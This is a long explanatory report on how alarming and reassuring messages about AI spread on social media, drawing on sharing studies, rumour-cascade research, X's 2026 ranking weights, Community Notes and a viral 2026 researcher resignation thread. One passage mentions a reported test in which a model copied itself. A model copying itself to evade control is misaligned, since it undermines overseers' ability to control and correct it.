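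A feed might also show a frightening video only to a small group of people who like such videos, which would both raise its share rate and limit its reach. Or fear videos might come from smaller accounts, which Shin and Chaudhary couldn't check because they had no follower counts. Among creators who had posted both kinds of video, the fear videos' share rate was only 1.22 times as high. This suggests that much of the difference comes from who makes fear videos and who watches them. This ratio is the best estimate of what fear itself adds, although it rests on a small part of the sample.

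Labelling errors probably did not create the gap. Two people checked a sample and rejected about a third of the model's fear labels, but such errors put ordinary videos in the fear group and make the groups look more alike. With only the model's most confident labels, the ratio of share rates rose to 3, though the videos with those labels may also be the most extreme.

Accuracy is harder to separate from fear in this study. The researchers classed a video as a fear video only if it created *unnecessary* fear, so a calm report of a real food recall counted as an ordinary video. The study therefore compares alarmist videos with all others, including accurate warnings. Some fear videos also contained useful news. One reported a nationwide recall in frightening terms and got 36,891 shares from about 406,000 views, a share rate of 9 per cent. People may have shared it because they were scared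 or because a friend might have had the recalled food.

The comments suggest that viewers were more angry than afraid. Fear appeared in 4.6 per cent of comments on fear videos and 3.4 per cent of comments on the others. Anger appeared in 21.9 and 14 per cent, and the gap for disgust was similar. Viewers also argued more under fear videos. Replies that corrected a health claim were three times as common there, at 13.9 per cent, and replies that escalated the alarm were nine times as common, at 9.1 per cent. A typical fear video took 1.8 days to receive half its comments, compared with 1 day for other videos. If the same is true of videos about AI, a warning with a modest view count could still start a long dispute that includes corrections.

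### Stories about AI and jobs

The closest experiment on AI, by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd, appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Participants read a story about AI's economic effects, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing of Risk*. Some read that AI would affect "your income", and others read that it would affect "economies everywhere".

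The version about economies everywhere made AI feel more personally relevant to readers. Those who found AI more relevant saw greater economic risks in it, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story.

Perhaps readers who thought their own jobs were safe found a claim about "your income" easier to dismiss than one about the whole economy. In the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' 2022 announcement, the researchers suggest that people who see a severe risk share information to warn others. That explanation also fits the broader wording, because a threat to economies everywhere gives readers more people to warn.

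Only the first step of the path is experimental, because the researchers could randomly assign the wording but not relevance or concern. A person who already worried about automation before the study would probably report high relevance, high concern and high willingness to share, even if none of these caused the others. An effect also shrinks as it passes along the path. If the wording raised relevance by 0.3 standard deviations and each later step passed on 0.3 of the change before it, willingness to share would rise by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which is too little for an editor to notice.

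People's stated willingness to share is weak evidence of how much they will share. In the headline study about migrants and suicide vests, 51.1 per cent of Republicans said they would consider sharing the false story. TikTok viewers in another study shared fewer than one in 500 of the food videos they saw. The content and the question differ, but no plausible difference in content would explain a gap that large.

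People's answers about whether they would share a message are more useful for comparing two versions of it. If people overstate their willingness equally for both, the version that scores higher should also get more real shares. This fails when saying yes to one version seems more virtuous, as it might with a warning, because sharing a warning looks like helping. Cheung-Blunden and Zhou found a mismatch between intention and behaviour, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously for alarming messages in particular.

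Researchers often ask people whether they would share a message because real sharing is too rare to study cheaply. Suppose one version of an AI story is shared in 0.1 per cent of views and another in 0.12 per cent, a fifth more often. A researcher would need more than 400,000 views of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A platform or a large news site could get that many views in a day, but a university team with a few hundred paid participants could not.

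There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that put alarming and reassuring versions of the same AI message into a real feed and counted the shares. *Who shares about AI?* (Kirkpatrick, Boyd and Hmielowski, 2025) examined whether people who see more media coverage of AI also share more about it, but it used a survey of 567 Americans from November 2020, which cannot show whether coverage leads to sharing or an interest in AI leads to both. More generally, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Anxious but Posting?* reports that people who feel well informed about a topic are readier to post about it, and links anxiety to posting one's own opinions. Both kinds of people are probably more common now than in 2020.

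### How a high share count raises alarm

All these studies treat sharing as the result of a message, but later readers also see the share count. Curtis Puryear, Joseph Vandello and Kurt Gray tested whether seeing it affects readers, in eight studies described by Kara-Yakoubian (2024) in *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study*. They first looked at real tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19 and found that those with many shares often drew more angry replies. This could be because infuriating tweets get more shares.

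To rule that out, they ran experiments that showed nearly 1,500 people tweets with either high or low share counts. When the count was high, participants saw a greater danger to society and were more likely to say they would respond with anger. The researchers also invented a trend, "#dizzydogging", to test whether people would see a threat in something unfamiliar if it appeared popular. The effect was stronger for threats that participants already cared about. Liberals, for example, reacted strongly to viral tweets about climate change.

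A high share count could help an AI warning spread for reasons unrelated to its wording or truth. Suppose a celebrity reposts one of two equally alarming posts about AI and jobs in the first hour. Later readers see 20,000 shares on that post and 40 on the other, and some of them take the larger number as a sign that the threat is serious. If their angry replies lead the feed to show the post to more people, the gap widens. Puryear and his colleagues tested only whether share counts affect perceived danger and anger, and they measured anger partly by what participants said they would do. Their experiments concerned threats, so they don't show whether a reassuring post about AI would calm people more if it had 20,000 shares.

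## Tracing posts from person to person on Twitter and Bluesky

The belief that false news spreads faster than true news online comes largely from one study of Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades of rumours that fact-checkers had rated true, false or mixed. About 3 million people had posted or retweeted them between 2006 and 2017. False rumours spread faster and reached more people than true ones.

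### False rumours on Twitter

To find the cascades, the researchers collected English-language replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes or PolitiFact. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered, gathered that tweet's retweets and labelled the cascade with the site's verdict. The sites agreed with one another on 95 to 98 per cent of verdicts.

True cascades rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false ones involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went deeper than 10 retweets from the original tweet, but a few false ones passed 19. False rumours were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones after the researchers adjusted for the author's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Automated accounts don't explain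 the gap, because they sped up the spread of true and false rumours about equally.

Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that people like to share new information. They compared the topics of rumours shared by about 5,000 users with those of tweets the users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from those tweets than true ones did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets. True news can also be novel, such as the news in January 2025 that a cheap Chinese model had come close to the best American ones.

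The study compared cascades, not whole rumours. If ten people post a claim independently and nobody retweets them, the study counts ten cascades of one person each. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, so some true stories spread because many people posted them independently. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours found that true rumours averaged more shares, but they consider that sample too small and too early to settle the matter.

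Fact-checkers have little reason to examine a true claim that nobody doubts, which could have skewed the sample. Three students therefore checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and the false ones again spread farther and faster. But a rumour-detection program had selected these cascades, so neither sample represents ordinary accurate news.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

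A cascade that includes more people is usually also deeper and broader, so "farther", "deeper" and "more broadly" may all describe one difference. Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* by comparing true and false cascades of the same size.

In an invented example, small cascades have 10 accounts and an average depth of 2, and large ones have 1,000 accounts and an average depth of 6, whether they are true or false. Of 100 true cascades, 10 are large. Of 100 false ones, 40 are large. The average depths are:

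true: (90 × 2 + 10 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2.4

false: (60 × 2 + 40 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3.6

False cascades look 50 per cent deeper. To match the sizes, a researcher randomly selects 60 small and 10 large cascades from each group. Both groups then have the same average depth, (60 × 2 + 10 × 6) ÷ 70, or about 2.6. If large false cascades had been deeper than large true ones, averaging 8 instead of 6, the matched false group would have averaged 2.9 and a difference would have remained.

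In the Twitter data, matching removed almost all the structural differences between true and false news. In the cascades Goel's team had collected, differences between petitions, videos, pictures and news stories remained after matching, so the method can detect differences in shape when they exist. False news did produce larger cascades than true news. As Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but the two spread in much the same way if both get that far.

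A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. Juul, Strogatz and Ugander, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, point out that a cascade of four people always takes three infections and four recoveries. A more infectious rumour is more likely to reach four people, but the cascade's shape depends on the order of those seven events and on who infects whom, and infectiousness affects neither. True and false news may therefore spread by the same process, with false news more likely to be retweeted at each step. Ugander concluded that demoting large accounts, or putting warnings on posts that had passed through long chains, would slow true news as much as false.

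*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), however, examines 3.7 million individual retweets and finds that those farther from the original tweet attracted fewer retweets of their own. The drop was much smaller for false rumours, even after the researchers controlled for cascade size.

All findings about depth on Twitter rely partly on guesswork. If Carla reposts Ana's post after seeing it on Ben's page, both Twitter's and Bluesky's data link Carla directly to Ana, so researchers have to infer Ben's part. The potential for error grows with the size of the cascade, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). The number of accounts in a cascade does not depend on these guesses, so the difference in size is the firmest of the Twitter results.

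Facebook records whose post each person reshared. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) used these records to study about a billion posts from around the 2020 American election. They had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated false. These false posts travelled through longer chains of reshares than other posts, even when the researchers matched for size. But they spread more slowly and got fewer reshares, averaging 682 against 919 for all posts in the set.

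Facebook's rules probably explain much of the contrast with Twitter. A Facebook Page can have unlimited followers, while a user can have at most 5,000 friends. Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, but this policy did not cover ordinary users, who started 89 per cent of the false cascades. Falsehoods therefore travelled mainly from friend to friend, which is slow. Fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 of the posts true and had never rated most of the others, so the comparison is not strictly between false and true posts.

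### Inattention or preference

People may share a falsehood because they don't consider whether it is true, or because they care more about something else, such as showing which side they are on. A reminder to think about accuracy should reduce the first kind of sharing but have little effect on the second.

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) argue that preference matters most when a post provokes outrage, defined as a mix of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They studied more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, counting links from sources rated low in quality as misinformation. These links drew more outrage than links from trustworthy sources. On Twitter, the odds of outrage in the replies were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high, depending on the set of tweets. Some of that outrage may have been a reaction to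 the article being false.

Links that drew more outrage also got more shares, whether the source was trustworthy or not. This association was stronger for misinformation in all three Facebook comparisons and in two of the three on Twitter.

McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had individually rated true or false. When 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline, they favoured the outrageous ones, and whether a headline was true made no clear difference. When another 745 people judged the headlines' accuracy, they rated the true ones higher. Outrage had no significant effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones.

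The researchers concluded that accuracy reminders may not work well against outrageous falsehoods. People who share one can always say they meant that it was "outrageous if true". Someone might repost a false story about a chatbot trained on stolen medical records to show that they care about privacy, or a false story that a famous AI warning was a hoax to show that they are not gullible.

But inattention could also explain the experiments' results. People who can recognise a false headline when a researcher asks about accuracy may not think about accuracy before they share it. On Facebook, links with more angry reactions were shared more often by people who had not clicked on them, which could be a sign of carelessness or of indifference to the truth. Other emotional reactions showed a similar association, so the pattern isn't specific to outrage. In Kellogg Insight's *Feeling outraged?*,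 Brady himself says outrage puts people in a state in which they pay little attention to accuracy, which is close to the inattention explanation. A better test would give accuracy reminders to people who see either outrageous or mild falsehoods. If outrage makes people indifferent to the truth, the reminders should work less well for the outrageous ones.

### Applying the rumour studies to AI

None of these studies compared true and false claims about AI. About 45,000 of the Twitter cascades were about politics, and technology was not among the seven most common topics. The Twitter data end five years before ChatGPT was released. False political news spread farther than other false news, so a false claim about AI and elections might travel farther than one about a model's test scores.

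Many of the most alarming and most reassuring messages about AI are forecasts, so the Twitter results could apply only to the factual claims in them and to their reports of what people believe. The results give some reason to expect a false account of a laboratory test to get more retweets than an accurate one, but no reason to expect this only of alarming accounts.

These results are also consistent with most viral posts about AI being true. Suppose that one in ten posts that make factual claims about AI is false, and that a false post gets 70 per cent more retweets than a true one. If each true post gets 10 retweets, the false one gets 17, and the ten posts get 107 in total. The false post then accounts for about 16 per cent of retweets, which is more than its 10 per cent share of posts but still a small minority.

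A count of false posts can also miss true posts that are used to mislead. Resnik and co-authors (2025) show how Twitter users can use accurate articles from reliable outlets to support misleading narratives. For example, people might share an accurate report that a model copied itself in a test as proof that AI has escaped human control, or one about a failed chatbot project as proof that AI doesn't work.

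### Reactions to DeepSeek R1 on Bluesky

Huynh and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1 and tried to separate spread through the network from spread driven by outside influences. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025, but public attention peaked on 27 January, when its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

The researchers adapted a standard model of epidemics. At any hour, a user is "susceptible" if she has not yet posted about DeepSeek, "infected" if she has posted within the last 24 hours and "recovered" if she posted earlier but has since stopped. For each user, S, I and R are the probabilities of being in each state, and they change as follows:

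change in S = −βeS − μS

change in I = βeS + μS − γI

change in R = γI

The term βeS represents spread through the network, where e is the expected number of accounts a user follows that are currently posting about DeepSeek, and β is the hourly rate at which each of those accounts prompts the user to start posting. The external term, μS, covers people who start posting regardless of what the accounts they follow are doing, for example because they saw the news on television. The term γI covers people who stop posting.

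If β is 0.001 and μ is 0.0002 on a quiet day, a user who follows five active accounts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of starting in the next hour, almost all of it from the network. If μ rises a hundredfold on the day of a big story, her chance rises to 2.5 per cent, most of it from outside the network.

Huynh and colleagues estimated γ from how quickly people stopped posting. They gave μ one value for 27 January, estimated from users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek at the time, and a lower value for all other times. They fitted the remaining parameter, β, separately for successive periods of a day or more.

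They summarised network-driven spread with a reproduction number:

R₀ = (β ÷ γ) × λ

The ratio β ÷ γ is roughly the chance that an active account draws in a given follower before going quiet. λ reflects the network's structure. It is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who follows whom, and it tends to be higher when accounts have more connections. Posting can grow through the network alone when R₀ is above 1, but below 1 it dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

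| Group | Posted about DeepSeek | External rate on 27 January compared with quiet days | R₀ at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer scientists | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economists | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |
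| Artists who use AI (unreliable) | 4.3% | 0 times | 1.15 |
| Artists who reject AI (unreliable) | 1.2% | 954 times | 0.39 |

The artists' figures mean little because only about 12 of the artists who use AI and 29 of those who reject it posted about DeepSeek, and fewer than 15 people in each group did so more than once.

Economists had a very strong external reaction, but their R₀ was barely above 1. A front-page stock-market crash can make many economists post on the same day without prompting from colleagues. Their posting fades with the news unless they take up one another's posts. The external figure also compares each group with its own quiet days, so it can be very high for a group that rarely mentions DeepSeek. AI researchers probably had the lowest reliable figure because they were already discussing the model.

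A well-connected network doesn't guarantee spread either. Computer scientists and the genetics group had almost the same external reaction, and the genetics group's λ was more than twice as high. But the fitted values imply that an active computer scientist had about a 1.3 per cent chance of drawing in a given follower, compared with 0.3 per cent in the genetics group, so the computer scientists' R₀ was twice the genetics group's.

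The two groups of activists had almost identical external reactions, but posting peaked 2.9 days after 27 January among activists for AI and 1.4 days after it among activists against AI. In the model, the difference comes from stronger network-driven spread among the supporters. The supporters may instead have kept reading about DeepSeek after the first day. The model raises the external rate for only 24 hours, so it counts any later reaction to the news as network spread. It may also count shared interests as influence, because people who follow many AI enthusiasts are likely to be enthusiasts themselves and might have posted anyway.

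The gap between the activists rests on about 69 supporters and 94 opponents who posted, and Huynh and colleagues gave no margins of error. Their model treats people who return to the topic after a break as new participants, which may inflate β. They also counted every post that mentioned DeepSeek, whether it called the model a threat or a bargain. The results therefore describe how attention to an AI event spread, but cannot show whether alarm or reassurance spread better.

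### What happens after a viral hit

Posts about DeepSeek soon fell back to a low, steady level. European news outlets usually didn't keep any of the extra attention from a viral post either. For the 9,514 viral Facebook posts they had identified and 3,624 viral YouTube videos, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared each outlet's engagement in the following weeks with a forecast based on the weeks before. They left out the day of the viral post or video.

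Over two weeks, engagement differed significantly from the forecast after only 32 per cent of the viral Facebook posts and 30 per cent of the YouTube videos. Decreases were slightly more common than increases, so fewer than one in six of these posts and videos was followed by a significant increase. Effects that appeared quickly also tended to fade sooner.

Outlets whose engagement had been falling before the hit tended to do better than forecast afterwards, and those whose engagement had been rising tended to do worse. Sangiorgio and colleagues suggest that an unexpected story can revive an audience's interest, while a hit at the end of a long build-up is the last burst of that interest. The forecasting method could produce some of this pattern by itself. If an outlet's engagement rises from 100 to 120 in the two weeks before a hit, extending the trend gives a forecast of 140 two weeks later.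 Engagement that stays at 120 then counts as a decrease, even though it hasn't fallen.

These were established news outlets, and most already had a regular audience. An unknown person whose first post about AI reaches millions has far more room to grow and might gain more from it than the outlets did.

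## How X's feed decides which posts people see

Someone with few followers can reach millions of people on X, because the site's default feed, "For You", shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. X released code for this feed in January 2026 and updated it in May, but didn't release the ranking weights until August. Anyone can use the weights to estimate which kinds of message about AI the feed favours.

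### From a few thousand posts to 35

According to X (2026), its feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that software finds elsewhere on the site by matching them to the user's recent activity. The January version used the last 128 posts the user had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Someone who spent an evening arguing about AI doom could therefore soon see more posts about it. The mix varies between users. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, thezvi (2026) checked a single feed and found that 27 per cent of its posts came from followed accounts in April and 37 per cent in July. Three people who ran a similar test earlier in the year got between 5 and 16 per cent.

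*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, traces what happens next. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, picks 50 and shows 35, which leaves some spare in case later checks remove a few. To rank the candidates, a model makes about sixty predictions for each one, mostly probabilities of actions such as liking or reporting it. The score is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by its ranking weight:

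score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Social Media Today reported these figures, which match the settings that *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copied from X's repository. Some coverage confused the weights with multiples of a like. Business Today, for instance, gave a follow a weight of 8, but its actual weight is 4, which is 8 times that of a like. Likewise, a copied link has a weight of 20, which is 40 times that of a like.

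The formula uses the probability that one particular user will report or like a post, and it produces a different score for every user. It doesn't count reports or likes that have already happened. A popular misreading was that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468.

Rare actions also get higher weights partly because they are rare. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link. The chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a copied link adds 0.02, even though copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like.

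### Two invented posts about AI

Imagine an alarming post that says AI will wipe out most office jobs within two years, and a calm one that explains how an accounting firm uses AI to check invoices. For a certain user, the model puts the chance of a like at 3 per cent for the alarming post, a reply at 2 per cent and a tap on "not interested" at 0.1 per cent. For the calm post, the chances are 5, 0.4 and 0.05 per cent. Leaving out every other action, the scores are:

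alarming: (0.03 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 5) − (0.001 × 43) = 0.072

calm: (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.004 × 5) − (0.0005 × 43) = 0.0235

Although the user is less likely to like the alarming post, its expected replies give it a score three times as high. It would lose that lead if the chance of a "not interested" tap rose from 0.1 to about 0.21 per cent, or one tap in 470 views. At 0.3 per cent, its score would fall to −0.014.

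Viewing time could also change the result. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so if the seconds enter the formula unscaled, ten extra predicted seconds would raise the calm post's score to 0.0635. A clear explanation that people read to the end could therefore score close to a provocative one-liner.

The formula favours posts that provoke replies without annoying people too much, and these can be reassuring posts about AI as well as warnings. A post telling illustrators that AI art is progress and that they should stop complaining might draw more replies than a warning about job losses.

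The formula doesn't include accuracy. Accuracy can affect a post's score only through what people do, such as muting accounts that have misled them. But correcting a false post can raise its score, because a predicted reply counts the same whether it corrects the claim or praises it, and quoting a post to debunk it counts five times as much as reposting it.

But the public code has gaps. Gregor Wiedemann's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that it is less transparent than it looks, because a learned model now selects the posts, and readers cannot identify its biases as they could with the explicit rules in earlier versions. X has also withheld the systems that use its chatbot, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the site's rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X's Keith Coleman says outsiders can run the ranker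 themselves, but commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that they cannot confirm that the site runs the same code.

### Friends, strangers and frequent posters

X adjusts the scores before it fills the feed. It squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so the alarming post at −0.014 would rank below every post with a positive score but could in principle still appear. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. When several posts by one author are candidates for the same feed, the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent, which puts anyone who posts a dozen warnings in a morning at a disadvantage. The system can also lift one little-seen post by a new author with fewer than 1,000 followers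 to around fifteenth place.

The largest adjustment applies to friends, meaning users who follow each other. It raises the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20. With the same probabilities as before, a friend's calm post would score 0.0835 and rank above a stranger's alarming post, which would score 0.054 after the discount. If a friend had written the alarming post, it would score 0.372, because the bonus adds most to posts that are likely to get replies.

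X introduced the bonus partly to reduce "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, acknowledged that angry replies had led the feed to show people more of what angered them. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said a "15x boost" for friends had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, a claim that rests on his word. The code actually makes the reply weight four times as high, because it adds 15 to a weight of 5.

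### Changes up to December 2026

X has kept adjusting the weights. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.5 in late September, around the time a researcher's resignation thread spread on the site, and reached −55.7 in early December. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to about 0.71. If an ordinary reply still weighs 5, the alarming one of the two invented posts would now score 0.066 and the other 0.028, a smaller ratio than before.

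Under a newer rule, X labels posts that ask for reactions ("Reply YES if you're worried") and, according to its documentation, doesn't count predicted replies when ranking them. Without the reply term, the alarming post would score −0.034. The public code lacks the final switch for this rule, so it may not be active yet. It is also unclear how often X would label a post that provokes an argument without asking for one.

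The code also contains a rule, now switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity". In the example, with the August weights and the discount for strangers, the rule would lower the alarming post's score from 0.054 to 0.016, just below the calm post's 0.018. It might also catch much accurate news. People are reluctant to "like" a report that a chatbot company has leaked its users' medical records, but many would repost it as a warning. The frightening food videos on TikTok had a similar pattern.

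### Experiments on what feeds do

Researchers have also measured what feeds show people and how it affects them, though none of the experiments below was about AI content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the posts that the ranking system put at the top of 806 users' feeds and the posts those users would have seen in chronological order, then asked the users to rate both sets.

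Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the system chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the time-ordered set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the political posts the system chose and 38 per cent of the time-ordered ones. Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts. Milli's team then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but the hostile posts it removed came mostly from users' political opponents, which could leave users in more of an echo chamber.

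A study of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 links such mismatches to replies. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues compared the values users reported with those a language model identified in the posts they saw. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts tended to match the users' values, with a modest correlation of 0.302. Posts that the feed amplified had a modest negative correlation with those values, at −0.150.

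Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replied more to posts that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but X's documentation at the time gave them up to 27 times the weight of a like. In August 2026 a reply had 10 times the weight of a like, or 40 times for friends, so the mismatch between feeds and users' values may have changed. The study was also observational and cannot prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Bernstein interprets the findings as a sign that platforms treat all engagement as a desire to see more of the same. If so, an artist who keeps replying to posts praising AI art would see more of them.

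*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports a feed experiment run without X's cooperation. Before the 2024 American election, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people who had seen fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt about 2 points colder. The experiment was randomised, but it changed exposure to only one kind of content and did not test what X's own system does.

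For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or the time-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration.

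Turning off the ranked feed had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). This is probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking stopped. The ranked feed also showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets. If it did the same with posts about AI, people would hear about a new model more from activists and less from reporters, but this wouldn't show whether the posts were accurate.

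The best evidence on accuracy comes from Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to time-ordered feeds during the 2020 election campaign. These users spent much less time on the sites but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, some of which Facebook's ranking had apparently been holding back. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so its usual ranking may hold back less. Even so, a feed that ranks by engagement can include rules that demote unreliable sources, and removing the ranking removes those rules.

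### Community Notes

X's main public check on accuracy works outside the formula. Volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections or additions with links to sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note below a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To decide this, it fits a statistical model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

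The model infers the viewpoints from patterns of agreement, so raters don't have to state their politics. If only one camp rates a note well, the viewpoint term accounts for those ratings and the note's helpfulness value stays low. In X's basic model, a note needs a helpfulness value of about 0.4 to appear. A note with 200 good ratings from opponents of AI could therefore stay hidden, while one with 30 from a mix of both sides appears.

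Notes reduce sharing once they are visible, but they often arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 40,000 posts with proposed notes and compared those whose notes appeared with similar posts whose notes didn't. After a note appeared, a post got 46 per cent fewer reposts and 44 per cent fewer likes than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only about 12 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived.

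Community Notes on AI messages should work best for factual claims and reports of what people believe, because notes can correct little in a forecast except the evidence it cites. Raters may also split into camps on disputed questions, in which case even an accurate note may never appear.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok has used a similar sum with more emphasis on viewing. In 2021, the New York Times obtained an internal document with a simplified formula that added up predicted likes, comments, playing time and whether the user would play the video at all, each multiplied by a value. TikTok has not published its current values, so nobody can repeat the worked example for its feed. It has said that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest and that an account's follower count is not a direct factor. A home-made warning about AI from an unknown user can therefore find an audience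 if early viewers keep watching.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes an older version of that site's system. The system ranked videos by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks had promoted deceptive videos that people abandoned. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company had since added surveys asking viewers whether a video was worth their time. A two-hour interview about existential risk could do well under these rules, while the same argument in a short post on X would depend more on replies.

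Goodrow also said that human evaluators judge whether the information in a video is reliable, and that YouTube uses their ratings to train its systems to recommend fewer videos it considers close to harmful misinformation. X's formula includes no such check on accuracy.

X's feed has become more like those of the video sites. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October 2026 X improved its predictions of viewing time and began to look for posts that people finish. This could help long explanations of AI, whether alarming or reassuring, but the article notes that a post can hold attention without being accurate.

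## A researcher's resignation thread, September 2026

At 8.04 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted seven messages on X from an account with almost no history. He wrote that he had resigned that day from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A week later, the first post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

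Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code, and was not a safety researcher. Later in the thread, he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He said that Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. In the sixth post, he was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, though he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

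### From the first post to 169 million views

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event | Views of the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, 7.46 p.m. | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive about the resignation | None yet |
| 8.04 p.m. | Coxon posts the thread | 0 |
| By 8.19 p.m. | Three AI policy advocates quote it | Unknown |
| 9.27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses it | Unknown |
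| 9 September, morning | Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor JB Pritzker cite it | 86 million |
| 9 September, evening | Coxon appears on CNN, having also spoken to Fox News that day | 123 million |
| 10 September | Senator Ted Cruz calls it "scary as hell" | 150 million |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI progress | 167 million |
| 15 September | Debate continues | 169 million |

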